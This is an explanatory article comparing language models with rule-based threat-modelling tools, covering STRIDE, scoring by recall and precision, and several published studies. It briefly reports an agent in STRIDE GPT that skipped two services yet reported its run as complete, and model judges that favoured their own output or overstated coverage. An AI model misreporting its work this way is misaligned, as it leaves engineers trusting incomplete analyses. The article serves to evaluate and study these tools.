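# Cybersecurity threat modelling with general-purpose language models, compared with specialist tools

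## What threat modelling is and what the specialist tools do

Threat modelling means examining a system's design to find what could go wrong with its security and deciding what to do about it before an attack. The system may be a phone app, a hospital's records service or one new feature in either. The result is a threat model, which describes the system and lists the threats to it and, usually, countermeasures. Engineers have long done this with whiteboards and checklists, and later also with software that derives threats from a diagram. General-purpose language models, which are trained for many tasks rather than specifically for security, can now write the same kind of document from a few paragraphs of description. Judging how well they do it requires knowing what the older tools do, and those tools differ from one another more than the label "security tool" suggests.

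### The four questions

Most modern practice is based on four questions. Fifteen practitioners agreed on the wording in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, where the first question is "What are we working on?" and the second is "What can go wrong?" The third asks how the team will respond, and the fourth asks whether it did the job well enough. People often change the first to "what are we building?". Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dislikes that version because it encourages a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts, which cost the most to change.

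The answer to the first question is usually a drawing, and the answer to the second is a list of threats. For the third, a team can fix the problem, remove the feature, accept the risk or pass it to someone else. The fourth is hard to answer. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues acknowledged in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article from Microsoft, that there was no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, still found no agreed benchmark.

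"What can go wrong?" also has answers at different levels, which are easy to confuse. For an online shop, one threat is that an outsider might read the customers' records. This is a statement about the design, and it holds before anyone has written any code. SQL injection, the mistake of letting a visitor's text run as part of a database command, is a class of weakness. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists it as CWE-89. If the shop's search page makes that mistake, the shop has a vulnerability, a real flaw in a particular piece of software. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public register that numbers such flaws. The "Heartbleed" flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. A flaw that a company finds and fixes in its own website usually gets no number.

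A tool that works only from a design can identify a threat but cannot confirm that the vulnerability exists, while one that works only from code may find the vulnerability without showing what the business could lose.

### From a diagram to a list

The usual drawing is a data flow diagram. Hernan and colleagues build it from outside parties (people or other systems), processes (running code), data stores (files, databases) and the data flows between them. They add trust boundaries, dotted lines that separate parts of the system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a company's own servers. Analysts will miss threats to any component they leave out of the diagram. In the paper's worked example, a sales-reporting system, the first draft showed a database that nobody read, because the customer had never mentioned the readers.

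STRIDE supplies the threats. The name is an acronym for six kinds of them, and Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDESEA*, call it the most prominent classification in academia and industry. At first Microsoft's engineers brainstormed over their diagrams. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, reported that brainstorming went a lot better with some structure, and the structure they settled on, "STRIDE per element", is a grid of which kinds apply to which parts of a diagram:

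| Kind of threat | Property it breaks | Outside party | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | yes | yes | | |
| Tampering: changing data or code | Integrity | | yes | yes | yes |
| Repudiation: doing something and denying it | Non-repudiation | yes | yes | | |
| Information disclosure: exposing data to the wrong people | Confidentiality | | yes | yes | yes |
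| Denial of service: making the system slow or unavailable | Availability | | yes | yes | yes |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | Authorization | | yes | | |
| **Kinds per element** | | **2** | **6** | **3** | **3** |

Elevation of privilege is blank for a database because a database only holds data and runs at no privilege level, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* explains. Repudiation is also blank for a data store unless it holds logs, according to the same post, because an attacker may flood a log to hide what happened.

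Now reduce the online shop to its smallest useful diagram: a user, a web application and a database. Four flows connect them. The user sends a request, the application sends back a page, the application queries the database, and the database returns a result. A tool that applies the grid mechanically lists

2 (user) + 6 (application) + 3 (database) + 4 × 3 (flows) = 23 candidate threats.

If the database also keeps the shop's logs, the total is 24. In general, a diagram with *e* outside parties, *p* processes, *s* stores and *f* flows gives 2*e* + 6*p* + 3*s* + 3*f* threats. Real diagrams are larger, and *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) gives a typical size of 10 to 150 elements. At the shop's average of a little over three threats per element, a 150-element diagram would have nearly 500.

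Such a list covers every box and every arrow, but its entries are generic. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, gives an example in which a traditional tool words the first entry as "User can be spoofed", which is as true of a bank as of a multiplayer game. In his 2008 paper, Shostack makes a similar complaint about "tampering with a data flow", which means very different things for a web request and for a message between two programs on one computer. Many entries also don't matter. Microsoft's post *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and acknowledges that most of them are not meaningful. For example, if a component serves every caller alike, it makes little difference who is calling. Somebody still has to go through the entries and decide which ones matter, and according to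 the post, that analysis is what makes the exercise valuable.

Even the completeness is limited to the grid, which its makers derived from CVE records and cases that Microsoft's security team had handled. Shostack did not claim the grid was universal. He thought that one of its blank cells, "information disclosure by an outside party", described some privacy problems well. Hernan and colleagues point to a deeper gap, which is that parts that are each safe alone may be unsafe when connected.

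Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker, which it calls the most important and most difficult part of the work. Shostack had found in 2008 that advice to think like an attacker was meaningless to many engineers, and he suggested asking a security expert to think like a professional chef to see how it feels. The two positions are compatible. Mechanical lists such as STRIDE exist because most people who need a threat model cannot think like an attacker.

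### How the rule libraries work

The best-known threat-modelling tool is Microsoft's, which is free. According to Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool*, the user draws the diagram with elements from a template and fills in properties for each. Elements have subtypes, so the tool can list more threats for an unencrypted web connection than for an encrypted one. The engine then applies its rules, each with one condition for including a threat and another for excluding it. The rule for cross-site scripting (planting a script in a page so that other visitors' browsers run it) includes the threat whenever the target of a flow is a web server or web application. It excludes the threat if the user has set both "Sanitizes Input" and "Sanitizes Output" to yes. In the shop, the request from user to application would trigger this rule. The tool works from the diagram and doesn't check these settings against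 the application's code, so one wrong setting can remove a real threat from the list.

The count of 23 does not describe this tool's output. Rains, in *New Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool 2014 Now Available*, announced a switch from STRIDE per element to STRIDE per interaction, in which rules consider a source, a target and the flow between them together. How many threats come out then depends on the template. (The overview page from Microsoft nonetheless advertises "STRIDE per Element".)

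Threat Dragon is an open-source tool from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Its older documentation describes rules that suggest threats for each element, which the user accepts or ignores one by one. Parts that the user marks as out of scope get no suggestions. According to OWASP, the current version also supports other schemes, including LINDDUN, which covers privacy. Its engine uses each element's properties as context for its suggestions, according to OWASP's *Threat model diagrams*.

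IriusRisk, a commercial product, works on a bigger scale. *The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, from IriusRisk, describes thousands of rules that run on Drools, a general business-rules engine, and can add threats, mark them as mitigated and recalculate risk. The building block is the "risk pattern", a reusable bundle of use cases, threats, weaknesses and countermeasures that, according to IriusRisk, users can import into a model as a unit. In a questionnaire published by MITRE, the company promises to add more links to CWE entries with each release, roughly every three months.

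All three products draw their threats from a library that people wrote beforehand. Shostack (2014) warned in *Threat Modeling Tools* that this may limit analysis to the known threats in the library, because such tools "currently" could not reason by analogy from a related threat as an experienced person does.

### Tools that work on code

A static analyser looks for flaws in source code without running it. The simplest ones match patterns, such as a call to a function known to be risky. More thorough ones, such as CodeQL, trace outside input from where it enters the program through assignments and function calls, and raise an alarm if it reaches a dangerous operation without passing through a step that makes it safe. In the shop, that path might run from the search box through two or three functions into a database command. The analyser needs lists of entry points, dangerous operations and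 steps that make input safe, so it too depends on a library. It also has to approximate, because no program can answer every question about what another program will do, so it produces some mixture of false alarms and missed flaws.

Fuzzers run the software on large numbers of generated inputs, often thousands a second, and watch for failures. Coverage-guided fuzzers, which AFL made popular, keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and generate variations on it to reach further into the program. Engineers often build the program with extra checks that stop it at the first misuse of memory, which might otherwise go unnoticed. A fuzzer reports the input that caused the failure, so there is seldom much doubt that something went wrong, but this doesn't establish whether an attacker could exploit it. Ordinary fuzzers miss errors that cause no visible failure, such as an online shop showing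 one customer another customer's order.

Some failures occur only on inputs that random testing would almost never produce. Suppose a program breaks only when a 32-bit number *x* satisfies 3*x* = 21. A random guess has about one chance in four billion of triggering the failure. Hernan and colleagues remark that developers might dismiss such odds, but an attacker can create the conditions on purpose. Symbolic execution lets defenders find these inputs deliberately too. The tool treats *x* as an unknown, records the condition at each branch in the program, and passes the conditions to a solver, which returns *x* = 7. KLEE and angr are well-known symbolic execution tools. The number of paths limits this method, since thirty independent yes-or-no branches already produce more than a billion. In practice, engineers often combine symbolic execution with fuzzing and use the solver only for branches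 the fuzzer can't get past.

### What a general-purpose model does differently

A general-purpose model has no rule library and does not need a diagram, although many models accept one. It takes a description and writes threats, both in ordinary language, drawing on patterns in its training text. Verreydt and colleagues show the difference on a facial recognition system. The traditional tool produced "User can be spoofed", while a language model described an attacker who gets past the recognition with a high-quality photograph or video of the legitimate user. Under Microsoft's guidance, a well-written threat identifies the attacker, the preconditions, the attacker's actions and the consequences for the people affected, and the language model's version comes much closer to this.

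The same slides include weaker examples. ChatGPT listed brute-force guessing with the standard remedies, rate limits and lockouts. Another tool's list of threats included an instruction to log all authentication attempts, which is a countermeasure. Verreydt and colleagues describe this as mindlessly repeating common security knowledge, and the result is as generic as the old list, though better written. A model also lacks the grid's one guarantee, that all 23 cells are considered, and a second run on the same description may produce a different list. However, it may identify a threat that doesn't fit any cell in the grid.

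Many new "specialist" products are wrappers around general-purpose models, which blurs the line between the two kinds of tool. The other tool in that comparison, *STRIDE GPT*, is an open-source program in which the user enters the type of application, how people log in, whether it is accessible from the internet and whether it handles sensitive data. The program sends these details, with instructions to apply STRIDE, to whichever model the user has chosen from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or several others. Reference cards add catalogued material from OWASP and MITRE, partly to stop the model from inventing catalogue numbers. ThreMoLIA, which Jedrzejewski and colleagues proposed in April 2025 for applications with language models inside them, likewise combines a fixed prompt with documents it looks up, including earlier threat models. Their first trial shows why a wrapper helps. Given vague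 instructions, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo replied with a question about which framework to follow.

Recent versions of *STRIDE GPT* also include an agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads a codebase, plans which parts to examine and writes threats for each. Version 0.20, from 2026, checks every code snippet that the model quotes against the actual file before recording the threat. According to the release notes, the earlier planner left out two of the six services in crAPI, a deliberately vulnerable practice application from OWASP, and the program still reported the run as complete. A per-element rule engine could not have skipped any of the six services if they were all on its diagram.

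The specialist tool IriusRisk now also has an AI assistant, called Jeff. A security-trained model differs from these wrappers because further training on security material changes the model itself. *STRIDE GPT* uses a model as its maker released it, so a test that compares *STRIDE GPT* with a plain chatbot may be comparing two sets of instructions to the same model.

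## How to score a list of threats

To decide whether a rule-based tool or a chatbot has produced the better list of threats for a system, a researcher usually compares both lists with a reference list of threats that count as correct. Someone has to write the reference list, and a person or program has to decide when two differently worded threats are the same. A formula then turns the matches into a score. Changing the reference list, the matching method or the formula can reverse the ranking.

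### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of the reference list that a tool finds. Precision is the share of the tool's own list that is correct. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), which tests models on reports about real attackers, gives the usual formulas:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP (true positives) is the number of correct matches, FN (false negatives) is the number of reference threats the tool missed, and FP (false positives) is the number of listed threats that match nothing. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

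F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one.

In this invented example, the reference list has 20 threats. Tool A, which applies fixed rules, lists 102 threats and matches 12 of the 20. Model B, a general-purpose model, lists 15 and matches 9.

| | Tool A | Model B |
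|---|---|---|
| Threats listed | 102 | 15 |
| Matches | 12 | 9 |
| Recall | 12/20 = 60% | 9/20 = 45% |
| Precision | 12/102 = 12% | 9/15 = 60% |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Tool A has higher recall, and model B has higher precision and F1. An engineer reads 8.5 entries in tool A's list for every match, compared with 1.7 in model B's. F1 gives recall and precision equal importance, but a team with a week to spare and a lot to lose from a missed threat might care more about recall and still prefer tool A. A more general formula, F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), treats recall as β times as important as precision. With these numbers, tool A scores higher than model B only when β is above about 3.5.

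The example also assumes a one-to-one match between listed threats and reference threats, which real lists don't always have. If three entries all describe the same stolen password, the scorer has to decide whether to count them as three correct entries or as one correct entry and two duplicates.

### What goes in the reference list

The simplest reference is one expert's threat model. Batista's master's thesis, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling* (2025), uses a list of 17 threats that Batista wrote for SUNDIAL, a platform that a Portuguese research institute uses to manage sustainability data. Such a list is specific to the system and stays at the level of the design, but it leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. Its length also affects the scores. Batista's list has two threats each for spoofing, tampering and repudiation, while the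 standard prompt in *STRIDE GPT*, the tool under test, specifies three or four of each kind. Even a flawless answer would therefore include at least one unmatched spoofing threat, which caps precision for spoofing at two thirds.

Having more than one person write the reference list helps somewhat. Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, had two security engineers work together on the threat models for their cloud designs, though two colleagues may well overlook the same thing. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, built four separate baselines to represent novice and expert human threat modellers. Unlike a single list, separate lists can show which level of human work a tool's output resembles. But they still omit any threat that nobody thought of, and a match with a novice's list may only mean that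 the tool made a novice's mistake. Merging the lists doesn't solve this either, because each tool's recall then depends on how many of the added threats it happens to match.

The third option is to use the known flaws in a deliberately vulnerable application as the reference, instead of a human threat model. Security trainers publish such applications for people to practise on. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used 7 known flaws in one, AzureGoat, and 63 in another, VulnBank. The great advantage is that the flaws certainly exist. However, the reference covers only flaws that the application's makers put in or later recorded, so a tool gets no credit for finding a serious design threat that has no matching flaw. The score also depends on the mix and number of flaws. Ten of VulnBank's 63 concern its AI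 customer support, so a tool with no threats of that type in its library can't score above 84%. With only seven flaws in the AzureGoat reference, a single match moves the score by 14 percentage points.

Public practice applications also bring a risk of leakage. GPT-5, the model in that study, could have seen material about both applications in training. Adamov and colleagues renamed the applications before giving the model their diagrams and descriptions. This makes recall by name less likely, but a model might still recognise the architecture.

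### Deciding whether two threats match

A person can see that two sentences describe the same attack even when they share no words. In the study by Adamov and colleagues, an expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable. It is hard to decide how generous to be. In the online shop, the threat that an outsider reads customers' records might or might not cover an SQL injection flaw in the search page. A scorer who says it does will probably credit the same vague sentence with covering every other flaw that exposes those records. Adamov and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping still depends on an analyst's judgement. Scoring by hand is also slow, because comparing every entry in tool A's list with every reference threat would mean 2,040 comparisons.

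Automatic matching is faster, and its crudest form counts shared words. Batista tried two such measures, BLEU and ROUGE, and points out that they fail on phrases such as "a lack of comprehensive audit logging" and "the logs are missing", which mean much the same but share no words. With the standard prompt, none of the three models tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5) scored above 0.033 out of 1 on BLEU for any kind of threat. Some scores also varied widely across three runs of the same test, and Batista concluded that the scores were of little use for judging the models.

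Sentence similarity tries to compare meanings instead. A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way. The researcher picks a threshold and counts every pair above it as a match. Mollaeefar and colleagues used this kind of model to compare 56 generated threat models with their human baselines, a comparison that would have taken people a long time.

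The similarity threshold can decide the result. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) used similarity to link the steps of possible attacks to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. The matching works in the same way as matching threats to a reference list. All 1,585 steps in the test had a match at a threshold of 0.2, but only 52% did at 0.6. The study used 0.3, where almost everything matched, and a panel of language models then accepted 29% of the nearest matches as defensible. One rejected match linked an insider's permission to use a database with "Serverless Execution", a technique for running code on a cloud provider's machines. Both descriptions use cloud computing vocabulary, but having a permission is not the same as running code.

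Text similarity can make a model look more accurate than it is. In *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024), a system for banks built on Llama-3.1-8B reached a text similarity of 0.98 to the reference, but its precision and recall were both 0.73, so more than a quarter of its answers were wrong. Threat models for banks use many of the same phrases, whether or not they identify the same threats.

Another automatic method compares only the threats' category labels. For example, the reference might have an information-disclosure threat in which an outsider reads the shop's database, while a model lists one in which an employee loses a backup disk. The labels match, although the threats have almost nothing in common. A list with one entry under each of the six STRIDE headings would match every STRIDE label in any reference.

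Finer labels make the test harder, so the same model can score very differently on the same task depending on the classification used. Munshi and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's recall against several classifications, using the same inputs and no worked examples in the prompt. Recall was 97.4% on STRIDE and 88.1% on the OWASP Top 10, a list of the ten most critical web risks, but only 42.8% on ATT&CK and 38.4% on CWE, which both have hundreds of entries.

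The choice between labels and similarity also changed the ranking in that study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.1 on sentence similarity, 0.82 to 0.75, but trailed it on STRIDE labels, 84.7% to 97.4%. Munshi and colleagues think Claude captured the meaning in different words. Its similarity score may also have benefited from their use of an earlier Claude model to format the reference threat models. They excluded that model from the test, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet may write in a similar style.

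A second language model can also judge the list. Batista gave Gemini 1.5 Pro both lists and asked it to score, from 1 to 5, overall consistency, technical plausibility, and whether the targets, weaknesses and attack methods agreed. The program averaged eight scores for each criterion. Plausibility counted for only 10% of the total, because a threat can make technical sense without being valid for the system being modelled.

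Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge, was also one of the models tested, so it scored its own output. Leo and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges were too lenient and favoured their own output. Batista's scores show no obvious favouritism, at least for spoofing, where the judge gave its own threats an average of 3.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.8 and GPT-4.5's 4.1. But a model may also miss the kinds of mistake it makes itself, and averaging eight of its scores won't correct that.

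Leo and colleagues took more precautions. Their panel had three raters with different instructions, followed by a fourth model that could confirm or lower a score but never raise it. The raters agreed well on the ATT&CK matches, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1). A judge from a different model family agreed with the panel on 12 of 14 matches. On the five-level quality grades, it gave the same grade only about half the time and was usually more generous when it differed. These checks show that the scores are fairly consistent, but the scores could still be wrong because both model families may share a blind spot, as Leo and colleagues acknowledge.

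In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), human experts reviewed a model judge's assessments of reports on real attacks and attackers, and largely agreed with them. The conditions were favourable, because senior security experts had helped to write the rules, and the judge had the correct article to compare with and had to justify each decision. A judge of threat models seldom has such a complete answer to work from.

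### Why studies leave precision out

Precision is a problematic score for a list of threats because the list has no natural end. An entry that matches nothing in the reference may be nonsense, or it may be a real threat that the reference's author missed, and precision counts both as errors. Adamov and colleagues say that there is "no theoretical upper limit" to the number of valid threats, and they report only recall (which they call coverage), the share of known flaws that at least one threat covers.

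In an example from Batista, the reference list has two spoofing threats. An attacker could steal a login token from the browser, or somebody else could use the login link that the platform sends by email. Gemini 1.5 Pro listed three: phishing the institute's employees, exploiting a flaw in its remote-access server, and intercepting the emailed link. Only the last is close to a threat in the reference, so recall is one in two and precision is one in three. The other two are generic, as Batista says, but precision counts phishing as a false threat even though the institute's employees log in remotely and could be phished.

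In the invented example, suppose an expert reads tool A's 90 unmatched entries and accepts 40 as distinct, valid threats. Tool A's precision rises from 12% to 51%, although its list hasn't changed. If the expert then adds those 40 to the reference, which now has 60 threats, tool A's recall rises to 87%. Model B's list hasn't changed either, but its recall falls from 45% to at most 25% because it listed only 15 threats.

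This is a good reason to distrust a precision figure, but a score that leaves out precision doesn't penalise padding. Combining two runs of a model can never lower recall, however many bad threats the second run adds. Adamov and colleagues acknowledge that a tool with high recall may still produce irrelevant threats. Their system uses a language model to remove invented content before scoring, and they plan to report precision separately.

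### Whether anyone can use the result

A threat can match the reference and still be of little use to the engineer who reads it. For example, "User can be spoofed" arguably matches any spoofing threat against a user. Verreydt and colleagues note that most evaluations rely on precision and recall, and they propose asking whether a description is useful. They consider a description useful if it is actionable, motivated and "instantiated". An actionable description identifies the design flaw and proposes a remedy, a motivated one explains why the threat matters, including its likelihood and impact, and an instantiated one is specific to the system.

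Their examples from a facial recognition system show that a description can meet one of these criteria but neglect another. The system stores each face as a feature vector, a set of numbers describing it. ChatGPT's description covered the risk that malware might steal the stored vectors and included a recommendation to encrypt them in protected hardware, which an engineer can act on. *STRIDE GPT*'s description was clearer about the consequences. An attacker could use a stolen vector to help identify the person, or to train a system to impersonate them.

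In ChatGPT's brute-force threat, attackers "repeatedly try different feature vectors". Verreydt and colleagues include it among their examples of mindless repetition. It is harder to spot as generic because it mentions parts of the system, but it would suit almost any login page if "feature vectors" were replaced with "passwords". Batista uses a similar test and calls a threat generic if it could apply to any system.

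These criteria need a reader's judgement, and readers may disagree about what helps them. For *I'm Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka interviewed 15 people, mainly software engineers and security experts, about what makes information actionable in the reports that threat-modelling tools generate. Verreydt and colleagues suggest further work on what makes users perceive a description as useful.

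Rating the quality of each entry can also favour a different system than counting entries does. Leo and colleagues compared their ten-stage system with a single agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had to produce everything in one output. The ten-stage system produced an average of 240 attack steps per application, against 87 for the single agent, but their panel rated the single agent's threat descriptions higher for quality, at 0.71 against 0.63.

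## Finding threats in a design: language models and threat-modelling tools

In May 2026, Adamov and colleagues, from the Blekinge Institute of Technology and the telecoms company Ericsson, compared ThreMoLIA, their own system running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's rule-based tool. They gave both tools the same drawings of two deliberately vulnerable applications, then counted how many of the applications' known flaws each tool's list of threats covered.

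### ThreMoLIA and the Microsoft tool

Jedrzejewski and colleagues originally planned for ThreMoLIA to start from a data flow diagram, apply published threat frameworks, and file each threat under a tactic in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The 2026 version can look up seven frameworks, three of which concern AI: ATLAS and OWASP's top-ten lists for machine learning and for language-model applications.

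AzureGoat, the first test application, is a web application on Microsoft's Azure cloud with misconfigured storage and identity settings. VulnBank is a mock bank with ordinary web flaws and a flawed AI customer-support feature. On VulnBank, ThreMoLIA worked first from the diagram alone and then with project documentation as well.

| Application | Tool and input | Flaws covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
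| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA, diagram and description | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft tool | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram alone | 46 of 63 | 73% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some documentation | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, both documented runs merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |
| VulnBank | Microsoft tool | 35 of 63 | 56% |

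Adamov and colleagues give combined scores of 65 out of 70 flaws for ThreMoLIA and 39 for the Microsoft tool. ThreMoLIA's score uses its merged result, which includes a run with extra documentation that the Microsoft tool never had. With the diagram alone, ThreMoLIA's total is 53 (76%), which is still well ahead, but by 14 flaws rather than 26.

Language models can use documentation, which gives them an advantage over rule engines, which can't read a requirements document. More documentation didn't always help, however. When ThreMoLIA got more of it, coverage fell slightly, from 54 flaws to 52. If merging simply pooled the two results, 48 flaws appeared in both, six only with less documentation and four only with more.

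### How much of the gap comes from AI flaws

The merged ThreMoLIA result covered all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support, and the Microsoft tool missed them all. Excluding these flaws, ThreMoLIA covered 48 of the remaining 53 (91%) and the Microsoft tool covered 35 (66%), which narrows the gap from 37 percentage points to 25. The AI flaws therefore account for much of the difference, but less than half.

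The comparison from the diagram alone, where the input was equal, is less clear. ThreMoLIA led 46 flaws to 35 there, but its lead on VulnBank's conventional flaws could be anywhere from one, if the 46 included all ten AI flaws, to 11, if they included none.

The results on AI flaws also probably don't show a difference between rules and language models as such, because ThreMoLIA could draw on three AI catalogues, and somebody could write rules from the same catalogues. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) treats OWASP's language-model list as a suitable reference for such threats, and describes earlier work by Mauri and Damiani that extended STRIDE to the data collection, training and deployment of AI systems. Adamov and colleagues did not test GPT-5 without the catalogues, which would have shown how much the model contributed by itself.

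AzureGoat is better evidence for the model, because none of the three flaws that the Microsoft tool missed there involves AI. All three are well-known kinds of web flaw. One was cross-site scripting, another let users reach other people's records by changing an identifier in a request, and the third let an attacker make the server send requests.

It is odd that the Microsoft tool missed cross-site scripting on AzureGoat, because it has a rule for this threat and covered every client-side flaw on VulnBank, a group that normally includes cross-site scripting. The AzureGoat diagram may have used element types that the rule doesn't cover, since much of that application runs as small cloud functions rather than on a conventional web server. If so, a different choice of symbol might have raised the tool's score from four to five.

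### Reasons for caution

Adamov and colleagues built one of the two tools and chose the applications, one of which has the kind of AI feature that ThreMoLIA was designed for. They relied on an expert to match threats with flaws, and they don't mention a second rater or any attempt to hide which tool produced each threat. They argue that the expert at least isn't judging whether a tool agrees with another expert's opinion.

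The Microsoft tool also had fewer attempts, running once per application while ThreMoLIA ran three times in each configuration. The scores come from "aggregated results", so if a flaw counted as covered when any of the three runs found it, even the figure of 46 reflects three attempts. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with the merged result, which cost more than a single run of the Microsoft tool.

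Coverage doesn't account for wrong or irrelevant threats. The results also don't include the length of either list, so an engineer can't tell whether covering 58 flaws meant reading 80 entries or 800. ThreMoLIA's filter for invented content offers some protection, but it relies on a language model to check a language model's output.

Renaming the applications made GPT-5 less likely to recognise them from its training, but a stronger test would use an application that was still unpublished when that training ended.

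The study shows that GPT-5, given catalogues and documentation, can cover many known flaws that Microsoft's rules miss. It does not establish how large this advantage is on conventional software when both are given the same input, or how much extra reading it requires.

### Products that combine rules and models

Many commercial tools combine AI with a rule engine. A May 2025 review from Aalborg University in Denmark found that three of six "AI-driven" products, including IriusRisk, used AI only to draw the system and a rule engine to identify the threats.

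The same work tested IriusRisk, ThreatCanvas (another commercial product) and *STRIDE GPT* on three systems for which people had already published threat models. Each tool received the same text. Five small open language models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, then judged which of the threats people had identified also appeared in each tool's list. A match had to have the same category, component and malicious aim. The percentages below are averages over the five judges.

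| System | Human threats | IriusRisk | *STRIDE GPT* | ThreatCanvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-queue application | 13 | 57 listed, 94% covered | 17 listed, 89% covered | 33 listed, 88% covered |
| Web application | 50 | 19 listed, 79% covered | 17 listed, 92% covered | 14 listed, 84% covered |
| Camera system with edge devices | 12 | 87 listed, 68% covered | 17 listed, 78% covered | 54 listed, 87% covered |

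Each tool came first once, so there is no overall winner. The percentages are almost certainly too high. A human judge checked the message-queue application and matched only 7 of the 13 threats for IriusRisk, 7 for *STRIDE GPT* and 9 for ThreatCanvas. This put ThreatCanvas first, whereas the model judges had put it last. On the web application, one model judge decided that *STRIDE GPT*'s 17 threats covered all 50 threats identified by humans. Some judges also contradicted themselves or lost track of the component they were supposed to compare.

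The threat lists are more informative than the scores. STRIDE GPT produced 17 threats for every system, regardless of size. IriusRisk produced 87 for the camera system, including many duplicates. ThreatCanvas gave every threat in a category the same description, countermeasure and risk level, whatever the component, and it was unclear whether it used rules or a language model to find threats. The Aalborg work concluded that language models come closer than rule engines to what a human team would write, but the evidence for this is thin. IriusRisk was the only product known to use rules to find threats, STRIDE GPT was the only one known to use a language model, and the two tied in the only human check.

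A rule engine applies its rules to invented components as well as real ones, so it can list threats to something that does not exist if a language model draws the diagram incorrectly. In one test, IriusRisk listed threats to a "Secrets Manager API" that the message-queue application did not have. Either the assistant had added the API to the diagram or the rules had brought it in with a component. The test procedure was to answer "yes" whenever the assistant asked whether it had understood the system, so nobody corrected the diagram.

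### Threats to a running Kubernetes system

A language model can also work from a scan of a system that is already running. *ThreatCompute* (Wimbauer, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) does this for Kubernetes, software that runs and manages applications in isolated packages called containers. The program collects the system's structure from Kubernetes and adds the results of two security scanners, which report known vulnerabilities and bad settings. The model, Mistral NeMo, then summarises each component, sorts the components into types, picks the goals an attacker might have for each type, and lists techniques for reaching each goal. For the last step, the prompt includes the relevant techniques from Microsoft's Threat Matrix for Kubernetes, a catalogue modelled on ATT&CK.

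They ran it on two deliberately insecure practice systems and scored it on one, Kubernetes Goat, whose training exercises use 30 techniques from the matrix. The program found 29 of them, which is 97%, not the 93% given in the paper. Two language models rated the descriptions of the techniques at 6.6 out of 10 on average. One of them, Mistral NeMo, had also written the descriptions. In a small calibration test, a rephrased correct description scored 7.1 and a description of an unrelated technique scored 3.0.

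The program found 29 of the 30 techniques, but listing all 48 techniques in the matrix without looking at the system would have found all 30. Its full output had 449 entries, each pairing a technique with a source and a target. Wimbauer and colleagues did not measure precision or run another tool on the same system, so the result doesn't show how much the model's analysis added to the catalogue. The program also does not examine source code or the application's web pages, so it can't find SQL injection, for example.

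The program helps engineers decide which threats in such a long list to read first. It estimates how many days an attacker would need to take over each component, based on the component's known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill, and then simulates attacks that favour the quickest targets. Of 200 simulated attacks on Kubernetes Goat by an attacker of intermediate skill, 122 ended in damage such as destroyed data. However, nobody has compared the estimates with how long real attackers take.

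### No comparison yet for late-2026 models

There appears to be no published comparison between a rule-based tool and a model released in late 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Mistral NeMo in July 2024, so the scores above are for models that are no longer current. In July 2026, Leo and colleagues compared their system, ThreatForest, with Threat Dragon and similar tools by listing what each can do, but they did not score them on the same application. They describe ThreatForest as a complement to such tools.

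Companies are adopting language models for threat modelling anyway. *Appsec roundup* (Shostack, 2026), published on 2 December, links to an account of how the travel company TUI does threat modelling for more than 100 teams with Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. It also mentions several new threat-modelling tools but no head-to-head test. Newer models would probably cover at least as many known flaws as GPT-5 did. It is harder to guess whether they would also list fewer irrelevant threats, because the GPT-5 study didn't measure that.

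### What fixed rules still offer

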